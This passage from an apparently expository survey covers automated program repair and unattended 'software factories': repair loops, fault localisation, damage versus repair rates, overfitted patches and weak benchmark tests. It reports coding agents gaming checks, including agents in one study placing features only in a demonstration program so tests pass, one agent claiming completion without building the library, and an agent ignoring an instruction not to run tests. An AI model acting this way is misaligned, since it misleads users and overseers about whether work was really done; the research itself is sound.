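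People who write scenarios cover only the cases they think of, and the model still judges whether each run fits the description. A more exact scenario leaves less to the model's judgement. An ordinary assertion can check an outcome such as "The session stops working within one minute" without a model. For outcomes this serious, a team would do better to write the assertion and use the model to judge matters such as whether a reply was helpful.

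### How well unread code has performed

McCarthy's account gives no defect rates. It also doesn't compare satisfaction scores with what customers experienced, so nobody outside the company can tell whether software that scored 95% served 95% of its users. Chauhan's article, from May 2026, adds practical advice and a list of failures, including agents that learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, but it gives no defect rates either. McCarthy has since left the company to found Diffusion, which according to the conference site Sched builds software factories for "high-consequence settings".

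PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* notes that only a few companies have written publicly about having nobody read the code. HumanLayer, which helps engineers use coding agents on complicated codebases, tried working this way and stopped. Its co-founder Dex Horthy described the experience in a talk, *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (2026).

HumanLayer's engineers stopped reading their code in July 2025. Three months later, the site was down and their agents could not solve the problem, however carefully the engineers prompted them. The engineers had to find the fault themselves in code they had not been reading. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, writes that the experiment lasted about four months.

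Horthy blames how developers train coding models. Training rewards a model when the tests pass and does not penalise it for leaving the code hard to change, partly because the problems caused by a bad design may take months to appear. As a result, changes in one part of the code keep breaking something elsewhere.

If Horthy is right, even with better judges, scenarios would not reveal that software is hard to maintain until somebody needs to change it. Software can satisfy every simulated user today and still be nearly impossible to repair. A team could look for early signs, such as repairs that take more attempts or cause more regressions than they used to. Horthy concedes that no good benchmark exists to prove the claim that models have hardly improved at keeping code maintainable, and one company's experience with the models of 2025 is not enough to settle whether it is true.

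A more favourable record comes from Twill, a hiring marketplace where members recommend people they know. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) explains that the company had outgrown the tools it was built on. A two-person team now merges changes around the clock. According to *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026), the number of merged changes rose from 31 in April 2026 to 931 in November. Urgent fixes to the live product, however, fell from eight in August to four in November, and those made for defects fell from seven to one.

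The platform launched in August, when, as Cate puts it, "theoretical validation met actual users and we found our blindspots". The checks before launch had missed those seven defects, as one would expect if real users did things nobody had thought to test. After each failure, the team looked for the whole class of bug and added a check for it. For many of the checks, the team must also confirm that the check can fail before trusting it when it passes. Cate reports that running all the automated checks consistently costs more than the AI.

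A count of urgent fixes leaves out defects that no one noticed and those that could wait for an ordinary release. Twill's checks also rely less on imitation than StrongDM's do. Most tests of its programming interface use a real database, and its payment tests use the test mode of the payment company Stripe. At Twill, an owner still approves changes to the database, a person accepts any change in how the screens look, and someone signs in and clicks through the application after each release.

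## How a failing behaviour is turned into a patch

Once a test, scenario or bug report shows that a program misbehaves, most repair systems reproduce the failure, find the code responsible, write candidate patches, check them, and then either choose one or give up.

### From a report to a chosen patch

Users describe failures in words, so an agent usually starts by writing a test that fails in the way the report describes. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Doctor* that this test can make the repair too narrow. In one case, the web framework Django displayed Chinese characters as codes such as `\u4e2d`, both in an editable form and on a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the read-only page broken. On a sample of 100 bug reports, an agent that wrote its own simple tests resolved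 74. With tests from each of three specialised generators instead, it resolved 71, 71 and 73.

The next step is to find the faulty code. An older method compares the lines that failing and passing tests run. One common formula, called Ochiai, scores each line as

suspicion = *f* / √(*F*(*f* + *p*)),

where *F* is the number of failing tests, *f* is how many of them run the line, and *p* is how many passing tests run it. Suppose that two tests fail and eight pass. A line that both failing tests and one passing test run scores 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. A line that all ten tests run scores only 0.45.

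Language models usually search the code and reason about the cause instead, and they often get it wrong. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 812 repairs that three models attempted on Java bugs. It found that 72.7% were faulty, and traced 45.9% of the faulty ones to a mistake about the cause of the failure.

An agent can attempt the same repair several times and get different patches, so it also needs a way to choose among them. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that makes up to five attempts at a bug and discards patches that fail its checks. It then picks the most common remaining patch, ignoring differences in variable names.

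### From evolutionary search to language models

GenProg, the repair tool from 2009, imitated evolution. It made many copies of the faulty program and changed them at random, by deleting a statement or inserting one from elsewhere in the program. It concentrated on statements that the failing tests ran. It then tested every copy, kept and combined those that passed the most tests, and repeated this until one passed them all. GenProg could not write new code, so it could repair the leap-year function only if the program already contained the right rule somewhere else.

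In 2012 GenProg's developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs. The title of their paper, cited in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), gives the cost as $8 per bug. All 55 patches passed the available tests, but *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) notes that a later study found GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105 bugs. GenProg's evolutionary search may not have helped much, since *ARJA* (2017) cites an experiment in which purely random search found patches more often and faster.

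Constraint-based tools work out what a repaired expression has to do and then construct one. For the leap-year function, the four tests require an expression that is true for 2000 and 2024 and false for 1900 and 2023. A solver searches for a combination of variables, numbers and operators that gives those results. It might find the calendar rule or `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`, because both pass the tests. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), the constraint-based tool Nopol found patches that passed the tests for 35 of 224 Java bugs, compared with 27 for a Java version of GenProg.

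Language models can write code that the program has never contained, without a solver. An early system, ChatRepair, gave ChatGPT the faulty function and the failure, then sent back the new error messages after each unsuccessful patch. It fixed 162 of 337 Java bugs for $0.42 each, according to the title of its paper, cited in *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026).

ChatRepair didn't have to find the faulty function, whereas an agent working on SWE-bench has to search the whole codebase. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined ten published test settings and found that five supplied the fault's location. Two repair rates for the same set of bugs can therefore measure different tasks.

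### A present-day repair loop

The following pseudocode combines the usual steps with some safeguards that later parts of this section explain.

```
repair(program, report):
    if chance_of_success(report) < minimum:
        return "no patch"

    tests = existing_tests + write_failing_tests(program, report)
    best = program
    results = run(tests, best)

    repeat up to max_rounds times:
        if results show no failures:
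            stop repeating
        place = locate_fault(best, report, results)
        for candidate in propose_patches(best, place, results):
            new_results = run(tests, candidate)
            if new_results fix a failure and break nothing:
                best = candidate
                results = new_results
                stop trying candidates

    if results show failures or reviewer_rejects(best, report):
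        return "no patch"
    return best
```

The loop replaces its best version only when a candidate does better on the tests, so a bad edit in a later round can't undo an earlier repair that the tests cover. The test results always describe the current best version. The system can also decline to proceed at two points, before it starts a repair and after it has a patch. Many agents instead let the model decide which tests to run and when to stop.

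### How many bugs current systems repair

SWE-Doctor is designed to prevent partial repairs like the one in Django. It writes a separate test for each behaviour requested in the report and runs the tests in a debugger, which can pause a program and show its values. It then gives its findings about where the failure began to an ordinary agent. Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor resolved 75.7% of 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for the ordinary agent alone. On 107 bugs from the harder SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, compared with 50.5% for the agent alone.

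SWE-Doctor cost $0.43 per bug on the first set and $0.64 on the second, or about $0.57 and $1.08 per bug resolved. OpenAI found that leading models can reproduce some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified from memory, which makes the scores on it less informative.

In these tests, a user had already described what was wrong. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, tested agents without such reports. They assembled 100 codebases containing 4,068 known bugs and told agents only to find and fix as many as possible. They kept a bug only if three models all classified it as recognisable from the codebase alone, for instance from its documentation.

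The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. It cost about $72 per codebase, or roughly $38 per bug fixed. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 2.5%, at about $2.20 per bug fixed. The researchers then gave both models more help on 20 of the codebases.

| What the agent received besides the code | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
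| Lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Lines to change, one run per bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Users' bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Reports and lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Reports and lines, one run per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

A description of the wrong behaviour helped Sol far more than the exact location of the fault. Without one, Sol fixed only 39.2% of the bugs, even when it was given the lines to change and could focus on each bug fully. The models could write the repairs, but without a report they often failed to identify what was wrong. In Anthropic's search for logic bugs, Mythos 5 similarly found nearly every bug once it had the rule the code was supposed to follow.

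Luna also did better when it handled one bug at a time instead of many in one run. With reports and locations, this nearly doubled its score and almost closed the gap with Sol. A team that already has good reports could therefore save money by giving them to a cheaper model one at a time.

The scores without reports may understate how useful the agents were. Agents got no credit for fixing bugs outside the researchers' list, and a bug counted as fixed only if all the codebase's original tests still passed, so one regression could cancel every repair in a run. Lieret and colleagues also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than Sol in CUA-SWE.

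### How much running the code helps

Running tests takes time, and the output uses tokens. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked whether running them improves repairs. They gave Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) 200 SWE-bench tasks each, once with no limits on running code, and once with instructions not to run tests and without the software the projects needed.

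Running code raised the share of tasks solved by only 1.25 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. When told not to run code, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. It sometimes ignored the instruction, so the researchers repeated 100 tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then solved 63, compared with 67 when it could run them. Samples of this size could miss a real benefit of several points.

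Memory may explain part of the result, because an agent that remembers a fix has little need to test it. The two conditions rarely produced identical patches, so the agents were not just repeating memorised fixes, but they could still have remembered roughly where a fault was. Another possible explanation is that the agents chose poor tests, since between 81% and 100% of the patches that failed the official tests had passed the agents' own checks.

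Feedback is much more useful when the tests are right. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models solve short Python problems and showed them the error whenever a program failed the reference tests. Each model had up to four rounds of repair. The share of problems solved rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set and by 16 to 30 on another, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

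Repair rates also depended on the kind of error. On the first set, models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that had failed because of an undefined name, but only 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong answer. The error message identifies an undefined name, but when the answer is wrong, the model has to work out which step of its reasoning failed. Feedback also can't supply background information the model lacks. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), a model that received only error messages over four rounds scored 11.75 percentage points below one that also received relevant information about the code.

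Instead of repairing a failed program, a model can write a new one from scratch. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the first set by repairing its programs and 90.9% by writing five independent solutions, which used twice as many tokens. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with independent solutions than with repair.

Each of Arimbur's loops stopped as soon as a program passed the tests used for scoring, so the scores could only go up. Without such tests, a loop has no reliable signal to stop.

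### Repairing code with no outside check

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied a loop of this kind. They took 20 programming-contest problems and 40 submitted programs for each, some correct and some not. In each of up to 100 rounds, a model read the current version of a program and fixed any bug it found. The researchers checked each version with hidden tests. The model never saw the test results, the earlier versions or the problem the program was meant to solve.

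The researchers measured the repair rate, which is the chance that one round turns an incorrect program correct, and the damage rate, which is the chance that it turns a correct program incorrect. They tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, with different starting programs, editing styles and amounts of randomness. The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 combinations. The table shows Gemini's rates when it always chose its most likely output.

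| Starting programs | Style of editing | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One small edit per round | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Correct | Whole file rewritten | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| Incorrect | One small edit per round | 0.023 | 0.261 |
| Incorrect | Whole file rewritten | 0.101 | 0.073 |

Many runs ended in a cycle. In one example, Gemini removed a `+ 1` from a calculation and put it back in the next round, each time with an explanation of why the existing line was wrong. It had no record of earlier versions, so it could not detect the repetition. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the final version worked depended on when the loop stopped. Small edits led to cycles more often than rewriting the whole file did.

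The researchers could also change how readily Qwen edited programs by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Turning this tendency down did not make Qwen better at telling which programs needed repair. Qwen stopped editing altogether, which preserved every correct program but repaired none of the incorrect ones.

### Where repeated repair leads

A simple model shows what these rates would do over many rounds. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct, *α* the repair rate and *β* the damage rate, and suppose that both rates are constant and the same for every program. After one more round,

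new *q* = *q*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *q*)*α*.

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − *q*)*α* = *qβ*. Solving for *q* gives

long-run share correct = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

With the rates in the table's first row, the long-run share of correct programs is 0.062/0.355, or about 17%, regardless of the starting share. If every program were correct at first, 71% would be correct after one round, 27% after five and 18% after ten.

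Now suppose that the system tests each edit and restores the previous version if the test fails. If the check rejects a share *c* of damaging edits and wrongly rejects a share *r* of good repairs, the long-run share becomes

(1 − *r*)*α* / ((1 − *r*)*α* + (1 − *c*)*β*).

| Damaging edits rejected | Good repairs rejected | Long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% | 30% |
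| 90% | 0% | 68% |
| 90% | 20% | 63% |
| 99% | 0% | 95% |

The model's repair rate is 0.062 in every row. A check that catches half the damage helps little, because without the check, damage is nearly five times as likely as repair. If the check caught all the damage, every program would eventually be correct, but at that repair rate, fixing the first half of the incorrect ones would take about 11 rounds.

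Real programs don't have constant rates. A given model can't fix some bugs however often it tries, and a program caught in a cycle never settles. The repair rate of 0.062 may also be too high for ordinary bugs, because it comes from programs that were correct until the loop damaged them, which the model could sometimes repair by undoing its own edit. For programs that were incorrect from the start, the repair rate was 0.023, and the formula gives a long-run share of 8%.

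### Whether the result applies to other loops

Wang-Lin and colleagues used small models and short programs, with a median length of about 40 lines. Developers' agents normally have a description of the task, some tests and a record of what they have tried. The missing description probably matters most, since without it even an expert often couldn't tell whether a program was correct.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested the same Qwen2.5-7B on Python exercises in which each function comes with a description. They gave it correct and incorrect versions of 27 functions, five times each, and asked for one revision, which could leave the code unchanged. Without any test results, it repaired 97 of the 135 incorrect programs and damaged none of the correct ones. However, the researchers had selected exercises that a model had already solved. The larger Qwen2.5-14B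 damaged 10 of the 135 correct programs under the same conditions, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

SWE-sweep offers some indirect evidence that repeated repair by stronger models does more good than harm. It ran ten Luna agents in sequence on the five codebases with the most bugs, with each agent starting from the previous one's code. The share of bugs fixed rose from 1.6% after the first agent to 3.5% after the tenth, although this measure misses any damage that the tests don't cover.

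Stronger models still undo some of their own repairs. Across four models, 28 repairs passed at some point in a run but failed at the end. That is few compared with the roughly 190 bugs that Sol alone fixed, and a system could avoid these losses by saving its best version. Strong agents also edit code that needs no repair, as Gloaguen and colleagues found when they gave agents reports of bugs that developers had already fixed.

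### When to stop

Gao and colleagues also derive a stopping rule from the two-state model. Another round without a check lowers the expected share of correct code whenever the program's current chance of being correct exceeds *α*/(*α* + *β*). With Wang-Lin's values of *α* = 0.062 and *β* = 0.293, the loop should stop once that chance exceeds 17%. When Gao's team gave the 7B model up-to-date test results, it repaired 113 of 135 incorrect programs and damaged 5 of 135 correct ones, which raises the threshold to about 96%.

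Those five cases of damage occurred because the model replied only that it was done, without repeating the code, and the experiment's software recorded the missing code as a broken program. A loop should give the model an explicit way to keep the code as it is.

Out-of-date test results caused more serious harm. One exercise used a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. An earlier revision had corrected the shift from 12 to 4, but when the 7B model received the old failure report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five attempts. With old reports, the 14B model damaged 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 when the reports were current. A system can prevent this by labelling each test result with the exact version of the code that produced it.

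In another experiment, the researchers made the 7B model revise three times, whether or not revisions were needed. With current test results, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision, but only 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. By then, the model had produced a correct program and later broken it in 16% of runs.

The researchers then worked out what would have happened if these loops had been allowed to stop. Stopping when the model signalled that it was finished would have accepted almost every program, and 29.5% of those would have been wrong. Also requiring the program to pass the tests available to the model would have cut this to 2.4%, while still accepting about 80% of runs. Requiring it to pass a separate set of tests instead would have accepted no wrong programs, but since there were only 30 exercises, the true error rate for that rule could still be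 as high as 9.5%.

Rejecting harmful patches can also prevent some repairs. In a live comparison, an ordinary repair loop damaged 13 of 135 correct programs, while a loop that tested each patch and kept the last good version damaged none. But the loop with testing repaired 93 of 135 incorrect programs, compared with 100 for the ordinary one. All 13 damaged programs came from three exercises, so the benefit is uncertain.

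Gao and colleagues tried four models on 24 old bugs from real projects, but the systems accepted only 27 patches in 1,152 attempts, too few to show whether the safeguards helped. With one of the models, six incorrect patches passed the safeguards, because a guarded loop can't catch errors that its tests miss.

### Declining to repair

A system can also skip a bug it probably can't fix, or withhold a patch that is probably wrong. Cambronero and colleagues tested both at Google on 174 human-reported bugs. Their agent attempted each bug 20 times, and only 11% of attempts succeeded, meaning that the patch passed a hidden test based on the real fix.

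A model read each bug report, without seeing the code, and predicted whether an attempted fix would succeed. Its instructions listed signs of an easier bug, such as a clear description and a precise location. The system attempted a fix if the model gave success a probability of at least 50%.

A second stage judged the finished patches. After the ordinary tests had run, one model call used the report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do, and another compared the patch with that description. The system could accept every patch the model approved, or only those with the highest confidence scores.

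The table's last column is the number of successful patches a reviewer would expect to see if the system showed one patch per remaining bug.

| Policy | Bugs remaining | Patches that pass | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt everything | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Decline unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Also withhold patches the model rejects | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Show only the top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% | 9 |
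| Show only the top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% | 6 |

Under the strictest policy, a reviewer would read about two patches for each success instead of nine, but the number of successes would fall from about 20 to 6. The 53% success rate is a rough estimate because only 12 bugs were left. Most of the lost successes came from bugs that the first stage turned away. The agent had fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts at each, and the first stage rejected about 30 of those 47.

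Using a model to judge patches worked less well when the patches had already passed a good test. Google's system also repairs bugs found by sanitizers, whose reports come with a test that reproduces the failure. For data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordinating, the model's judgement was no better than that test alone. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch that removes a race by making one part wait for the other can pass both the test and the model's review, but still be unacceptable to an engineer because it makes the program wait too long.

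## What a passing check proves about a fix

A repair loop usually stops when the tests pass. Whoever decides whether to use the patch still needs to know if the tests were relevant to the bug, if the patch restores the intended behaviour on untested inputs, and if it broke something else.

The leap-year function shows how these questions can have different answers. The table compares the original function with three attempts to fix it.

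| Version | Test for 2024 | Test for 1900 | Test for 2000 | Leap years from 1601 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (every fourth year) | passes | fails | passes | 100 |
| Excludes only 1900 | passes | passes | passes | 99 |
| Excludes every century year | passes | passes | fails | 96 |
| Follows the calendar rule | passes | passes | passes | 97 |

The test for 2024 passes before and after any of these edits, so it can't show whether the defect is fixed. The test for 1900 is discriminating, but it also passes on two wrong patches. One still treats 1700 and 1800 as leap years, and the other breaks the answer for 2000. The test for 2000 catches that regression, but only the count of leap years catches the error for 1700 and 1800.

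### Whether the check had anything to do with the bug

In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how often agents rely on checks like the one for 2024. They gave 110 tasks from 64 projects to an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from a newer collection of problems that users had reported after the model's training cutoff.

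The researchers recorded every check the agent ran after its first edit to the program. They separated the test code from the agent's changes and ran it on the original buggy version, the agent's version at the time of the check, and the version with the developers' fix. They set aside checks that gave unstable results or could not run properly on all three versions, for instance because a test needed a function that only the agent's patch contained.

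The agent ran 3,730 checks in 643 runs. Of those checks, 2,548 passed when the agent ran them and also gave usable results on the other two versions.

| Result on the buggy code | Result on the developers' fix | Checks | What the agent's pass meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 (39.5%) | The check detects the bug and accepts the developers' fix |
| Fails | Fails | 370 (14.5%) | The check detects a change but rejects the developers' fix |
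| Passes | Passes | 1,141 (44.8%) | The check says nothing about the bug |
| Passes | Fails | 30 (1.2%) | The check accepts the bug and rejects the developers' fix |

The last two rows make up 46.0% of the passing checks. All of them would have passed if the agent had changed nothing.

Most of these checks still have some use because they can show that a patch has not broken existing behaviour, but an agent may have no other evidence for its fix. When Xu and Wu let the agent work without any feedback on its checks, it submitted a patch supported only by uninformative checks in 23.8% of runs. In 72.9% of runs, at least one check failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's version. The study did not count checks from before the first edit, so it may overstate the uninformative share.

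The 370 checks that reject the developers' fix might later reject a correct repair because it differs from the agent's, if a team kept those checks as permanent tests.

Tests that agents add to real projects can have the same weakness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to speed up slow code and found that the tests accompanying 17 of 28 accepted fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Such tests may guard against regressions, but they don't show that the program became faster. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classified 86,156 changes by agents to test files and found weak or no explicit signs of an oracle in 80.2% of them. That classification relied on the text of the tests, whereas Xu and Wu ran each check to see what it could detect.

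### Telling the agent that its check was uninformative

Xu and Wu also tested whether agents would gather better evidence if they knew which checks were uninformative. They ran every task twice under each of three conditions. In one, the agent received no extra messages. In another, each new passing check triggered a general reminder to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported problem. In the third, the system ran each new passing check on the buggy code and told the agent the result.

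| Message after a passing check | Runs with only uninformative passing checks | Runs with a check that fails on the buggy code | Runs that resolved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 72.9% | 65.9% |
| General reminder | 21.4% | 75.8% | 66.0% |
| Result on the buggy code | 13.6% | 83.2% | 66.8% |

Reporting the result on the buggy code cut the share of runs with only uninformative evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, the researchers had set the smallest meaningful effect at 10 points, so the feedback clearly helped, but perhaps not by enough to matter in practice. The extra runs took a median of 11 seconds per task attempt.

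The feedback did not detectably improve the repairs. The share of resolved tasks was 0.5 points higher than with the reminder, and the confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.7. One possible reason is that a better test doesn't change a patch that was already correct. Another is that an agent can misunderstand the bug and write a test that fails on the old code but still expects the wrong behaviour.

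Better evidence may be more useful for deciding which patches to trust. The researchers built a statistical model to predict which runs had resolved their task. Given a random success and a random failure, the model ranked the success higher 52% of the time using only background facts about the task, compared with 50% for guessing. When it also used the quality of the agent's evidence, the figure rose to 69%.

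How much the feedback helps also depends on the agent. On a subset of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with only uninformative checks in 18.9% of ordinary runs, but in only 8.3% when its software required a plan and a separate verification phase. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate was 40.5%. The general reminder lowered that by 7.5 points, and adding the result on the buggy code did not detectably lower it further. These comparisons are too small to be precise, but they suggest trying the reminder first, since it takes almost no effort.

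### Patches that fit the tests too closely

The version that excludes only 1900 is an overfitted patch, meaning that it passes the available tests without restoring the intended behaviour. Researchers studied this problem long before language models wrote patches. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith and colleagues gave repair tools one set of tests and judged the patches with another. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, they found that patches generalised better when the tests used for repair were stronger. They also found overfitting in patches written by novice programmers.

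A passing test is evidence for a patch only if correct patches pass it more often than wrong ones do. Let *a* be the probability that a correct patch passes and *b* the probability that a wrong one does. The odds that a patch is correct then change as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (*a* / *b*).

Suppose 60% of an agent's patches are correct, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The test for 2024 passes on every version, so *a* equals *b* and the chance that a passing patch is correct stays at 60%. A test that accepts 95% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones raises the chance to 78%. If a second test has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, passing both raises the chance to 89%. If the second test accepts exactly the same patches as the first, as happens when a model writes several tests from a single misunderstanding, the chance stays at 78%.

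Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passing check. Suppose an agent can't fix a certain bug, but each of its wrong patches has a 10% chance of passing the tests. If it makes up to ten independent attempts and stops at the first pass, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of submitting a wrong patch. Long and Rinard found an extreme case in two older repair tools, where wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting those tools search more possible patches sometimes made them find fewer correct repairs.

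*Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment with language models on 449 tasks. The models could see tests that another tool had generated from the bug reports, but the benchmark's own tests were hidden from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o. Revision therefore produced more correct patches, but most of the additional passes came from incorrect ones.

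### Passing the tests without building the product

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes agents that passed nearly every test without delivering what the user had requested. The researchers gave agents a working data table built with React, a toolkit for web pages, and asked them to rebuild it for another toolkit, Angular. The instructions required a library that other programmers could build into their own applications.

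The researchers had 222 tests that compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. A library shows nothing on screen until an application uses it, so the tests operated a small demonstration program. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code.

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. One agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library passed 161. In the other 11 runs with access, the agents used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, at least one of the table's four main features worked only in the demonstration program. The library either had no working version of the feature or had one that the demonstration never called.

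The researchers confirmed this by replacing the library's code for a feature with code that did nothing. In one run with GPT-5.5, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. In a run with Claude Opus 4.7 whose demonstration did use the library, the same replacement made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent put everything in one 1,758-line file, created no library, and reported that it had completed the work.

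The tests checked only what someone using the table would see, but the customers were programmers who needed a library. The tests expected the right behaviour, and the agents had not tampered with them. Keeping the test code secret did not prevent the problem, because the agents could tell from the results alone when they could stop.

One remedy is for the tester to supply the demonstration program. Ma and colleagues did this for the runs without tests, where the agents had delivered only libraries. An agent that put a feature in its own demonstration program instead of the library would then fail that feature's tests. The study covers one task and two agents, so it shows that agents can do this but not how often.

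### How many patches that pass a benchmark are wrong

Several teams have re-examined patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) checked 877 such patches from three systems. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and running all of them exposed 68 wrong patches.

The researchers also generated tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. These tests flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the full set of developers' tests had not caught. The requirements may allow both behaviours, so a difference is not necessarily an error. One of the researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong, four right and 51 unclear.

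The study estimates from these results that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, counting none of the unclear cases as errors. The same calculation would give about 31% if all of them were errors, so much of the uncertainty is about what the software was supposed to do.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the benchmark's tests by having a model write faulty patches that passed them, then write new tests to reject those patches. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes.

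Whether some of these rejections are correct depends on how one reads the requirements. One task asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The new tests rejected 25 patches for not converting a numeric password to text. Yu and colleagues' summary of the task does not mention numeric passwords, so the patches are wrong only if Django should accept such passwords.

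A test writer who sees the developers' fix may also mistake its details for requirements. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them. If they had excluded those tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Lieret and colleagues screened for the same problem while assembling SWE-sweep. They describe one test that required the exact wording of an error message and another that required a helper function the developers happened to create.

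Harder benchmarks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues' method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests so limited that incomplete fixes pass. Engineers identified limited tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI's agents did so for 4.1%. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro.

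### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can behave correctly and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review patches as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the 296 AI patches they reviewed, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests.

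The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the reported problem.

The maintainers refused half of the patches, but not necessarily because the patches behaved wrongly. A maintainer may refuse a working patch because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas developers can normally revise their work after a review. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

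The refusals over code quality still matter to a team that lets agents repair code unattended, because behavioural tests can't detect code that will be hard to change. HumanLayer's engineers blamed this difficulty for the failure of their experiment with unread code.

### Removing the fix to see whether the bug returns

Removing the fix and rerunning the test is the simplest way to find out whether the test targets the defect. If the test still passes, it provides no evidence about the bug. For the leap-year function, this would rule out the test for 2024 and keep the one for 1900. Xu and Wu automated this check by running the agent's tests on the original code.

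A team can also remove one part of a patch at a time and rerun the test. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* uses this method to find unnecessary edits. If the agent's test still passes without an edit, that edit may not be needed. The method requires a reliable test, and only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches in the study came with one that the researchers could extract and that passed every time they ran it. The method can also mislead, because an edit may fix a case that the test doesn't cover. For example, if a leap-year function loses its exception for years divisible by 400, it still passes a test for 1900 but is wrong about 2000.

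A team can test a fix to running software by reproducing the conditions of the failure. *ORCA* (2026) presents a repair system for applications made up of many small services. The system installs the patched version, sends it the same traffic as before, and checks whether the signs of the fault have disappeared from the measurements. It also rejects patches that edit test files or weaken assertions, since an agent could otherwise make a test pass without repairing anything.

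These methods show that a test result or measurement depends on the fix, but not that the fix is complete. The patch that excludes only 1900 would pass, because the test for 1900 succeeds with the patch and fails without it.

### Tests from an independent source

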